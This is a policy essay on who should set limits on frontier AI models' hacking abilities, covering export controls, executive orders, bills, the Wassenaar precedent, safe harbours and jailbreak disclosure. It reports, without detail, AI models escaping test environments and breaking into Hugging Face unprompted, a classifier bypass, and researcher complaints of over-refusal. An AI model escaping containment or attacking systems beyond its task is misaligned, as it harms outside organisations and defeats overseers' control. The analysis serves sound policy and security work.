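In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers of access to AI models, run by regulators or an independent standards body rather than by laboratories. The first tier is for learning, and anyone could use its deliberately limited models, even anonymously. The second is for research and development, and users would have to register and face stricter checks as the models become more capable. The third contains the most powerful systems, which only vetted organisations could use and nobody could download.

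An assessor would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the harm possible in its field of use, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. The system would be placed in the highest tier that any of these ratings indicates. Autonomy has five levels, from 0 for a model that only answers prompts to 4 for one that can acquire resources or create other agents. If a coding assistant has second-tier capability but can work for long periods with authority to act outside its own program, its autonomy is level 3, which pushes it towards the top tier.

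This would give applicants an independent decision-maker, which the present schemes lack. But the proposal mainly sorts systems, while most of the difficulty in cybersecurity is in sorting people and tasks. Anthropic already offers Opus 5.5 to the public and to three kinds of vetted user, with different safeguards for each. A strict reading of the proposal would put many of today's coding agents in the top tier, and the volunteer maintainer would lose a tool that is now on public sale. Toh and Jain could avoid that by letting the body assign a tier to each combination of model and safeguards.

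In its August announcement, Anthropic suggests controlling the model's output instead. It argues that direct access is the riskiest kind because a malicious user can steer the model, while someone who receives only a finished patch or a security alert can do much less harm. Its Claude Security product, for example, runs Mythos 5 on code the customer owns and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but the customer can't ask it for an exploit. An attacker could also use a list of flaws, so the laboratory has to be sure that the customer owns the code. The hospital employee and the maintainer might have to prove little else. This approach would not help a penetration tester, who needs to direct the model.

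Governments have tended to decide whom to trust by country. Woodward and Rogoyski recall a rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It favoured eighteen close allies, nearly shut out countries under arms embargoes and capped the computing power that all other countries could import. The Trump administration rescinded it before its main obligations took effect. Such a list is crude, but with one in place allies would have known what access they could expect, which they did not know in June 2026.

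Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allies negotiate guarantees of access, but doubt that any guarantee would be fully believed. They note that Europe, despite decades of alliance with Washington, spent heavily on its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could still switch off GPS in a crisis. They therefore want countries to run open-weight models on computers they control, to pool resources with their neighbours and to keep up basic security.

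Open-weight models are only a partial substitute for closed ones. In British and American tests in July, Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in about twenty on average. A response team that mostly reads logs could manage with such a model, as Hugging Face did, but a team that has to work out whether a new flaw is exploitable would lose much more. Supply is also insecure, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese and Beijing could restrict future ones. An ally might do best to prepare an open-weight model for emergencies and negotiate for access to closed ones, starting with a period of notice before any withdrawal of access.

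## Who has the authority to set the limit

An ally negotiating for access to a model needs to know who can withdraw that access. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary withdrew access with one letter. But laboratories have mostly set their own limits, and by early December Congress had passed no law setting limits for them.

Authority to set the limit can mean legal power, the ability to make a decision that courts will enforce. It can also mean technical competence, the ability to work out what a model can do and whether a safeguard stops it. A third meaning is accountability to the public, which means that people can learn the reasons for a decision and can remove or overrule whoever made it.

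| | Legal power | Technical competence | Accountability to the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratories | Over their own models and customers, but not over rivals | High, since they build the models and see how people misuse them | Low, since they answer mainly to shareholders and customers |
| Executive agencies | Only what legislatures or the constitution give them | High in some offices and low in others | Indirect, through elected leaders, courts and legislative oversight |
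| Legislatures | Broadest, since they can create new powers and limit old ones | Low, since they rely on staff and witnesses | High, since voters can remove them |

Within the executive branch, one office can have the authority to set limits while another has the technical expertise. NIST (2026) reports that laboratories often give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and that specialists from across government can join the tests. But Jeffrey Kessler's bureau, not CAISI, issues export controls. When legislators asked Kessler about the bureau's analysis of Fable 5, he pointed to CAISI. It is still unclear how much the testers' opinion counted in June.

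### Voluntary review

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, ten days before the Fable 5 directive. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing. Officials had been arguing over how strict the programme should be and whether to make it mandatory.

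The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a review in four steps:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measure a model's cyber abilities.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines what counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
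4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order gives officials no power to stop a release. It also denies that it authorises any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If it were published, a developer could train a model to do badly on it, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which abilities worry the NSA. But the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the criteria, and that the public cannot comment on them as it usually can on federal standards.

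The firm also expects that companies could come to feel obliged to participate, even though participation is voluntary. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, warns that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts. In July, Kessler made staying out look even riskier by reminding companies that his bureau could limit a model's distribution.

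Few organisations know more than the NSA about how attackers work, but the agency breaks into foreign networks itself and would get each model before most defenders do. The order calls for restrictions on how the government uses a model during the review, but the resulting framework is not public, so outsiders can't check whether officials have written any.

Agencies had 60 days to design that framework, and a White House official said on 3 August that they had finished on time, according to The Next Web. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia went to Washington the next day to review it. The companies present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but the public does not know which models it covers or which partners get early access. Forlini's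 sources say a variety of smaller companies also attended, but Fortune's source says only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

The benchmark and the threshold for covered models are classified. The White House has also chosen to withhold the framework, which is not classified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, objected to "secret, voluntary rules". His complaint seems fair. A small laboratory that missed the meeting can hardly prepare for rules it hasn't read, and officials could explain how a review works and how they choose partners while keeping the test questions secret.

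### Export control

Lutnick's June directive used a power that Congress had created for other purposes. According to Mayer Brown, he cited two provisions. One, from a 2018 law, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Those services would probably want Mythos's hacking capabilities, so the concern has a basis. But the second provision applies to particular countries, and Lutnick required a licence for every country.

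Commerce has often used "is-informed" letters to stop a company from selling chips to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented. Such letters take effect without public consultation. They also don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, as Kessler told the House committee in testimony reported by S&P Global.

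The deemed-export rule extended Lutnick's order to foreign nationals inside the United States. The rule exists because people can carry knowledge home, and it does not apply to lawful permanent residents. It covers the "release" of technology or source code, so whether it applies depends largely on what a person receives.

An Anthropic employee who works directly with a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, fits the export rule fairly well. With the weights and the model's design, that person would have the whole model. A customer only sends a question and gets an answer. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software remotely was not an export. In 2016 it added that potential access to technology is not itself a release, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

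One possible reply from the government is that a user could ask a model enormous numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, which is called distillation. The Harvard essay compares this with working backwards from a finished program to something like its source code. A skilled person can do that, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program in the United States as an export. It would be odd to treat a model's answers more strictly.

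The better reply, suggested in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), is that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled hacking tool. But this would justify controlling only those answers, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. To defend the broader restriction, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The legal argument therefore depends on the same disputed facts about Amazon's bypass.

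In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power now. The bill does suggest this but doesn't prove it, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove a doubt. Anthropic's customer with employees in Canada filed its lawsuit on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls, so the court had little time to settle the question while they were in force.

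The Commerce Department could use export law more predictably. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish a control stating which technical features of a model concern it, so that every developer would know the threshold. That would make it harder to single out one company, but rival states would also learn something about what American officials fear.

### A request instead of an order

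Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

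OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June and released the model publicly on 9 July. It described its cooperation as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). No law required the company to agree, but when officials asked, Anthropic's two best models had been offline for almost two weeks under a government directive. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the directive, which suggests it might have cooperated anyway. Even so, a company in that position would have to think hard before refusing.

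A request can be gentler and more precise than an export control. American partners could use GPT-5.6 from the first day, and OpenAI didn't have to shut down a product that customers already relied on. But a request may leave nothing for a court to review. In an August letter, five Democratic senators asked the administration what legal authority it relies on when it tells a company, even informally, to change a model and mentions an export control as the alternative. They also asked how officials keep records of such demands (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

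### Statutes and bills

The European Union's AI Act puts binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and backs those duties with significant penalties. The European Commission can evaluate such a model, require the provider to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. An order to withdraw a model could hurt a company as much as Lutnick's letter did, but legislators debated this power and published its conditions before anyone used it.

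New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It doesn't require them to get a licence before releasing a model.

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in Congress by mid-September. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, one of the most relevant to limits on models, in the House on 23 July. It applies only to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and covers how they disclose risks, submit to audits and report incidents.

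Much of the argument has been about whether the federal law should preempt, or override, state laws. A proposal in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the three areas it covers. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revision that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The full text of that revision was still not public at the end of the month.

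Even if the bill passes, it may not settle much of the dispute between researchers and laboratories. A company can disclose its risks, pass an audit and report every incident while its classifier still blocks a maintainer's request for a proof of concept.

### A pledge

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment and to prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. They also agreed to have an internal team check these controls and to accept outside evaluation. Trump called the approach "self-policing".

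The accord is more specific than a general promise to be careful, and a company that publicly breaks it will be embarrassed, but nobody can sue to enforce it. It is also hard to carry out, because it requires preventing models from gaining unintended access, a technical problem the companies had failed to solve that summer.

In October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials with 120 days to report on AI risks. Under its reported charter, the group will consider whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Trahan criticised the group for lacking a lasting strategy backed by Congress. The pledge and the report might still lead to legislation, but for now the companies decide how to keep their promises.

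### China's draft ban

In October, China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban that would cover AI tools that can attack government networks or critical infrastructure, or threaten military targets. Ding and Anderson report that models officials consider "world-leading" could also face restrictions on overseas deployment.

The Chinese draft covers categories of tools, while Lutnick's letter named two products of one company. A category gives developers more warning, and Chinese laboratories can adjust before the ban takes effect. But almost any strong coding model can help attack a government network, so officials would still have a lot of discretion over which models to restrict. The term "world-leading" is vaguer still and describes a model's commercial value as much as its danger. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly sees these abilities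 as strategic assets.

An export ban also does not restrict domestic use, so a Chinese laboratory could comply fully while supplying the same tool to its own government's hackers. The draft could reduce the threat from criminals who now download Chinese models, but it would do much less to protect a foreign ministry that Chinese state hackers have targeted.

### Leaving the limit to laboratories

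One argument for letting laboratories decide is that they can see how their limits work in practice and change them quickly. Anthropic can see which requests its classifier blocks, test a change and put it into use within weeks, before a legislature could finish its hearings. A laboratory also faces some of the consequences when its limit is too strict or too loose. And its mistakes affect only its own models, not every company's as a bad law would.

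Anthropic's response to Amazon's bypass supports this view. The company had a new classifier ready within three weeks and later reduced the number of blocked sessions, which no official could have done for it.

The incidents of summer 2026 count against letting AI laboratories set the limit themselves. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had first escaped their test environment, and nobody had instructed them to attack the company. Forlini reports that Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents. Both companies probably knew as much as anybody about what their models could do, and they still failed to contain them. The people who bore the risk had not agreed to the tests and had no say in how the laboratories ran them.

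These incidents are stronger evidence about testing than about limits on customers. A classifier that blocks a customer's request for an exploit has no effect when laboratory staff have switched it off to test the model. The June order's 30-day review might not have helped either, because it covers models nearly ready for release, and a model can be dangerous in a test long before that. A rule on how to isolate a model during testing would have addressed the problem more directly.

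The incidents also do not show that a government would have contained the models better. Ding and Anderson report that the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment run by Britain's AISI, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. Like laboratories, government testers work with models that have no safeguards, so they need the same precautions.

The usual reason for a public rule is that a laboratory that tests carelessly can harm outsiders, and its competitors can't make it stop. Laboratories accept this to some extent. On 10 June, two days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to have the power to block a model if the tests found unacceptable risks, with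 protection against political favouritism. Anthropic could gain from a rule that also binds less cautious rivals, but it was asking for a power that officials could use against its own products.

### Leaving the limit to the executive

A government can require every laboratory to take the same precaution, so none loses business by being careful. Its intelligence agencies may know that a customer works for a hostile state. It also has to consider people who will never buy a model but whose hospital might be attacked. The events of June show how much depends on how officials use these advantages.

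Officials issued the letter about a day after they heard of Amazon's bypass. If the bypass had given foreign spies a way to shut down power stations, a slower process could have been disastrous. But the process did not require officials to hear Anthropic's evidence before the order took effect, or to review the order by a fixed date afterwards. They took eighteen days to lift the controls completely. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an essay in Transformer, called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

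Secrecy made the decision hard to check, even for the people responsible for checking it. Bloomberg, rather than the government, published the letter on 16 June. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* reports that Mike Rounds, the Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on military cybersecurity, said the same day that nobody had briefed him on the reasoning. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, thought the administration was right to treat such models as a security matter but also worried about the defenders who needed them.

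The suspicion of a political motive is harder to assess. The administration had been in conflict with Anthropic for months over military uses of its models, and imposed no similar control on the company's rivals. After the directive, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that each passing day proved he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon. Angus King, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, said the administration's hostility to Anthropic made him "a little skeptical".

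Other evidence suggests that officials had a real security concern. Amazon had found a real bypass, and Lutnick, not Hegseth, signed the letter. Two weeks later, officials also asked OpenAI to hold back a comparable model, which they would have had little reason to do if they only wanted to punish Anthropic. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the government turned to export controls reluctantly, after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. People close to Anthropic deny that it refused. The security concern was probably real, but hostility may have made officials quicker to compel Anthropic than they would have been with another company.

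Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had raised the danger before the directive. In February, when Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Warner complained of a "politicized directive". On 2 June he welcomed the new executive order and the NSA's role in it, which his committee had proposed in each of the last three years. But in his office's *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026), he said he would watch for officials who used the testing partnerships to press companies into changing their products or terms for partisan ends.

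Warner accepts that the government should test models but objects to officials using that power without published standards. He belongs to the opposing party and gains from criticising Trump, but his concern applies even if Trump's motives are good, because outsiders can't tell an honest decision from a vindictive one when officials give no reasons.

In August Warner signed the senators' letter, which called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". The senators asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, whether they would treat developers with similar models alike, and how a company could respond to an accusation. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. This format seems a reasonable way to protect secrets without hiding the whole process.

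The senators' claim that this unpredictability helps China is less well supported. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. This suggests that investors expected it to gain customers, but does not show that it did. The senators also suggested that American laboratories might be making their models refuse too much for fear of the government. But security researchers were complaining about Fable 5's refusals before the government acted, so government pressure can explain only part of the problem.

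### Why legislators have decided least

In one sense Congress took part in the June decision, because it had passed the 2018 law that Lutnick used. Legislators often give agencies broad powers so that officials can respond to things nobody foresaw. But an agency may later use those powers in a way that legislators never discussed, and it can act in a day while they need months to respond.

Legislators also depend on the executive for information. The House members who wrote to Lutnick in June had to ask him what evidence was behind his directive and, as Duncan (2026) reports, whether other companies should expect the same treatment. A legislator who has not seen the tests can criticise the process but can't easily say where the limit should have been.

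Even well-informed legislators have trouble keeping up with new AI models. Between the introduction of the FRONTIER Act in July and the end of November, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, each with different cyber safeguards. A law that listed permitted requests would have been out of date before the vote. Congress could avoid this by deciding who sets the limits, what evidence they need and how quickly they must explain their decisions, and leaving the details to people who can change them.

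Legislators haven't agreed on who should write such a law. AI falls under several committees, and some Democrats want a new committee to coordinate the work. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) adds that some Democrats feared another panel would complicate work they had already begun.

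The states have moved sooner, and the federal executive has tried to restrain them. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main federal attempts to override those laws over the following year was a statute. Congress had rejected a long freeze on state rules in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one from a budget bill, but it has found it harder to agree on an alternative.

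A legislator has little to gain from settling a technical dispute that few voters follow, and could take the blame if an attack came after a vote for looser limits. In one exit poll from November's elections, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined two issues, and someone worried about a data centre's electricity use may have no opinion on penetration testing.

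The Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still need some Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 to pass. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, about 31 and 11 more than the Democrats have. Congress may be able to pass a law on disclosure and incident reporting, since the FRONTIER Act has a Republican sponsor. A law that took away the president's freedom to restrict a model by letter would be much harder to pass, because either he would have to sign it or a large share of Republicans would have to vote to override his veto.

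## Consulting outside experts and protecting their research

Whoever sets a limit on an AI model usually knows less about defensive work than the people who do it every day. Consultation means asking those people for evidence while the decision can still change, though the decision-maker can overrule their objections. It differs from comment after a decision. The security leaders who signed the open letter in June could ask the Commerce Department to undo its directive, but they had no chance to improve it before it was issued.

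The department could have asked its own advisers. Katie Moussouris sits on its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, yet she learned what was in Amazon's report from Anthropic. She has said that Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. Officials issued the directive about a day after hearing of the bypass, which was too little time for a committee to meet but probably enough for one or two members to read a report.

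### The Wassenaar controls on "intrusion software"

Moussouris compares the June directive to an earlier mistake by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use technologies need an export licence. The group had 41 members for most of this dispute. Its decisions aren't legally binding, so each member applies the agreed controls through its own laws.

In 2013 Britain and France negotiated the addition of "intrusion software" to the Wassenaar export control list. They had good reason, because the Arab Spring uprisings had revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

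The group defined intrusion software as software built or altered to escape monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections. The software also had to extract data or change a program's normal operation so that the program would run instructions from outside. Many exploits do this, including those researchers write to prove that a flaw is real.

The group controlled the products that operate or communicate with intrusion software, such as the spying kits that companies sell to police forces, and the technology for developing such software, but not the software itself. The control on technology caused much of the trouble for researchers. A proof of concept that a researcher sends to a foreign maintainer could help someone develop intrusion software, and so could the information that responders in two countries share about the software an attacker is using. Just Security warned early on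 that countries would struggle to write rules that covered spyware such as FinFisher but left out vulnerability information and automatic updates.

In May 2015 the Commerce Department proposed an even broader American version. It would have required licences for commercial penetration-testing products, and potentially for any exploit sent abroad or given to a foreign national. It would also have removed exemptions for commercially available software, and it included none for security research.

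Many companies and civil society groups objected to the rule. WorldECR's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) reports that many of them expected it to discourage research worldwide and damage US national security. One objection, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*, concerned the shared email addresses that companies use to receive reports of flaws. A researcher can't know who will read a report sent to such an address, and if a foreign employee read it, the researcher might have exported a vulnerability without a licence. Symantec, FireEye and other vendors complained that the definition covered legitimate security products, because these also alter how other programs run.

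The department withdrew the proposal, and in March 2016 the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, said the United States would try to have the controls removed. Moussouris and another outside specialist, Iain Mulholland, joined the technical meetings from June. That December the other members still refused to accept narrower wording. They agreed to changes a year later:

- The control on software now covered only products specially designed for "command and control" of intrusion software.
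- Updates that a system's owner or operator had authorised no longer needed a licence.
- Nor did technology that people exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents, though governments kept the right to check that anyone using this exemption was complying.

Fixing the wording therefore took four years from its adoption and two and a half years from the American proposal. Even then, the fix was partial. Hinck points out that the definition of intrusion software stayed broad and might still have covered legitimate tools used for other purposes.

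The case is good evidence that officials can write a rule that covers far more than they intended, and that practitioners can spot the problem. Human rights and internet freedom groups also opposed the 2015 proposal, so it is hard to dismiss the objections as attempts by companies to protect their sales.

There is less evidence about how much damage the original wording did. In *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, published in The Hill, Moussouris wrote that paperwork could have delayed the response to the WannaCry worm by days or weeks. But the European Union had applied the controls since 2015, two years before WannaCry, and she doesn't mention any delay there. Defenders may have ignored the rule, or officials may not have enforced it.

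### How far the comparison works

Moussouris also cites the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. She writes in Luta Security's July essay that browsers and web services shipped with weak ciphers as a result, and attackers could easily steal data. In her view, controlling dual-use technology too tightly "only weakens your own side".

Officials again used broad wording when they restricted AI models. The June directive covered every foreign person and made no exception for defensive work. Because security teams are still international, a rule about foreigners can stop an American company from working with its own foreign staff, as companies warned in 2015.

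But a sender loses control of an exploit once it is emailed, while a hosted model stays on the laboratory's computers. The laboratory can monitor how a foreign customer uses it and cut them off later. Officials could therefore have let known defenders keep using Fable 5 with less risk than letting them export exploit code. This control also makes a suspension more effective. Moussouris says that restricting the models does "nothing to impede attackers", but attackers could not use Fable 5 while it was switched off. Her claim is stronger for open-weight models, which people abroad can keep and copy, as they can encryption software.

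Models also change much faster than the law did in the Wassenaar case. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow more than a thousandfold in four years. The trend may not last that long, but a correction to the wording that took four years would arrive after the models it was meant for had gone out of use. Consultation on models has to happen within days, so officials need to choose the experts, and clear them to see secret material, before a dispute begins.

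The 2017 exemptions would be useful in a government order but not in a classifier, because they depend on why somebody is sharing information. Officials can check that afterwards and punish anyone who lied, but a classifier has to decide within seconds and can't check. For example, the commerce secretary could have exempted incident response from his June directive, even though Anthropic's classifier had no reliable way to recognise a genuine responder.

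### What good faith means

Researchers who test other people's systems gain the knowledge that makes them worth consulting, but they risk breaking the law if they don't have the owner's permission. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, for good-faith security research. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, quote the department's definition, which has three conditions:

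1. The researcher accesses the computer only to test for, investigate or correct a flaw.
2. They work in a way designed to avoid harming anyone.
3. They use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety.

Suppose a researcher finds that a clinic's website shows patients' records to anyone who changes a number in the web address. Opening one record from a test account and telling the clinic would meet all three conditions. Downloading 10,000 records to show how bad the problem is would probably fail the second. Demanding money to keep quiet would fail the third, and HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* lists extortion as an example of bad faith. A tester with a signed contract doesn't need this protection, because the owner has agreed to the work.

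The policy restrains only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue. In a July 2026 case, a federal judge ordered the security firm Paradigm Shift to take down research it had published on an iPhone exploit, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research policy. Another company, Magnet Forensics, claimed that the work came from trade secrets a former contractor had seen. Paradigm Shift says its research was independent. If Magnet is right, this was not good-faith research. But according to the newsletter, the usual protections deal with anti-hacking laws and would not help even an innocent researcher against a trade secret or contract claim.

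The policy is also a poor fit for AI research. Someone who tests whether a model will explain how to make a weapon may be using an ordinary paid account and looking for a dangerous answer rather than a security flaw. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, said the department's wording doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

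American copyright law also creates risk for researchers, because it prohibits getting around the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, including one for security research. Jonathan Weiss requested another for research into bias in AI models. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Copyright Office refused in October 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* reports that Shira Perlmutter, the head of the office, said an exemption from copyright law wouldn't help because researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their platforms.

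When the U.S. Copyright Office refused the exemption, it clarified that techniques for testing AI don't violate this part of the law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed that clarification. The office issued its proposed rule for the next round on 28 October 2026, and renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. By the office's reasoning, though, a new exemption would do little for a researcher whose account a laboratory has closed.

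Two European governments are considering writing legal defences for researchers into statute, which would be harder to withdraw than a policy for prosecutors. Britain's plan would protect only British nationals with a particular professional accreditation, about 300 of the country's 69,600 cybersecurity professionals, and only while they scan systems exposed to the internet. They would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, without confirming it, so they could not write a proof of concept. Jen Ellis, who advises the British government, told The Record that researchers had hoped for much more.

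*Policy Pulse* reports that Latvia's draft would judge researchers by the outcome of their work rather than by their intentions. A court can establish whether someone copied data more easily than why they were looking. But a careful researcher who accidentally crashed a server might lose protection.

### Safe harbours and bounties

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI companies should offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith research that follows agreed rules. The legal part would be a promise not to sue, and the technical part a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for testing the company's models. Companies' terms prohibited most research of this kind, and some researchers had lost their accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Others chose safer topics to avoid losing theirs. The paper's account of these effects comes largely from informal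 discussions among its authors and their colleagues, so it shows that the problem was real but not how common it was.

The technical part is harder, because laboratories also close accounts to stop attackers. The paper suggests two ways to manage this. A laboratory could let universities or non-profit organisations vouch for researchers, which gives it somebody to hold responsible but leaves out people without such connections. Or it could give everyone a transparent way to recover a suspended account, which is fairer to independent researchers but interrupts their work while they wait.

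A safe harbour protects researchers from punishment but, unlike trusted access, does not change which requests a model will answer. A researcher testing a model's safeguards needs a safe harbour more than trusted access, because switching off the safeguards would remove what they want to test.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support researchers if somebody else does. It is voluntary and covers only those companies.

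Laboratories have been more willing to offer bounties than general protection. Researchers must apply to join Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, and Anthropic decides what to pay using an internal grading system. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) compares the disclosure channels that existed in August 2026.

| Channel for reporting jailbreaks | Who can report | What the researcher may say publicly |
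| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's bounty for biological, chemical and similar weapons | Accepted applicants | Nothing without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI's equivalent bounty | Accepted applicants | Nothing about prompts, answers or findings without OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone, without pay | The findings, once they agree on timing with Anthropic |
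| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | No formal programme that accepts jailbreaks | No agreed terms |

Anthropic opened the cyber channel after the June suspension. The channel also lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other laboratories. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two channels to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk, and the timing makes this plausible. A laboratory could reply that biological weapons justify more secrecy, but this would not explain why researchers can't discuss a jailbreak even in general terms after it has been fixed.

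The two writers have an interest in the matter, because Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for laboratories and governments, and Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks himself. Google doubts that disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, which it says take long-term work across several disciplines to fix. Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique within three weeks, which suggests that some jailbreaks are easier to fix than Google says.

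### Who should hear first about a broken safeguard

A researcher working alone finds a series of prompts that gets past a public model's cyber classifier and makes the model write a working exploit. The same prompts work on another company's model. For an ordinary software flaw, the usual practice would be coordinated disclosure.

UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* considers how far that practice suits AI models. In it, AISI and Britain's NCSC recommend that a laboratory define clearly what it wants people to report, deal with the weaknesses it already knows about before inviting reports, and make each report easy to track and reproduce. They also warn that sorting through reports can take a lot of work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They leave open how to handle an attack that works on several companies' models,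 and how public a programme should be.

A laboratory that hosts its model can protect every user as soon as it changes the classifier, because nobody has to install a patch. Researchers can therefore publish sooner after a fix than they could for a flaw in a browser or an infusion pump. But the change may block legitimate work, as it did with Fable 5. And if the prompts work on an open-weight model, its maker can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

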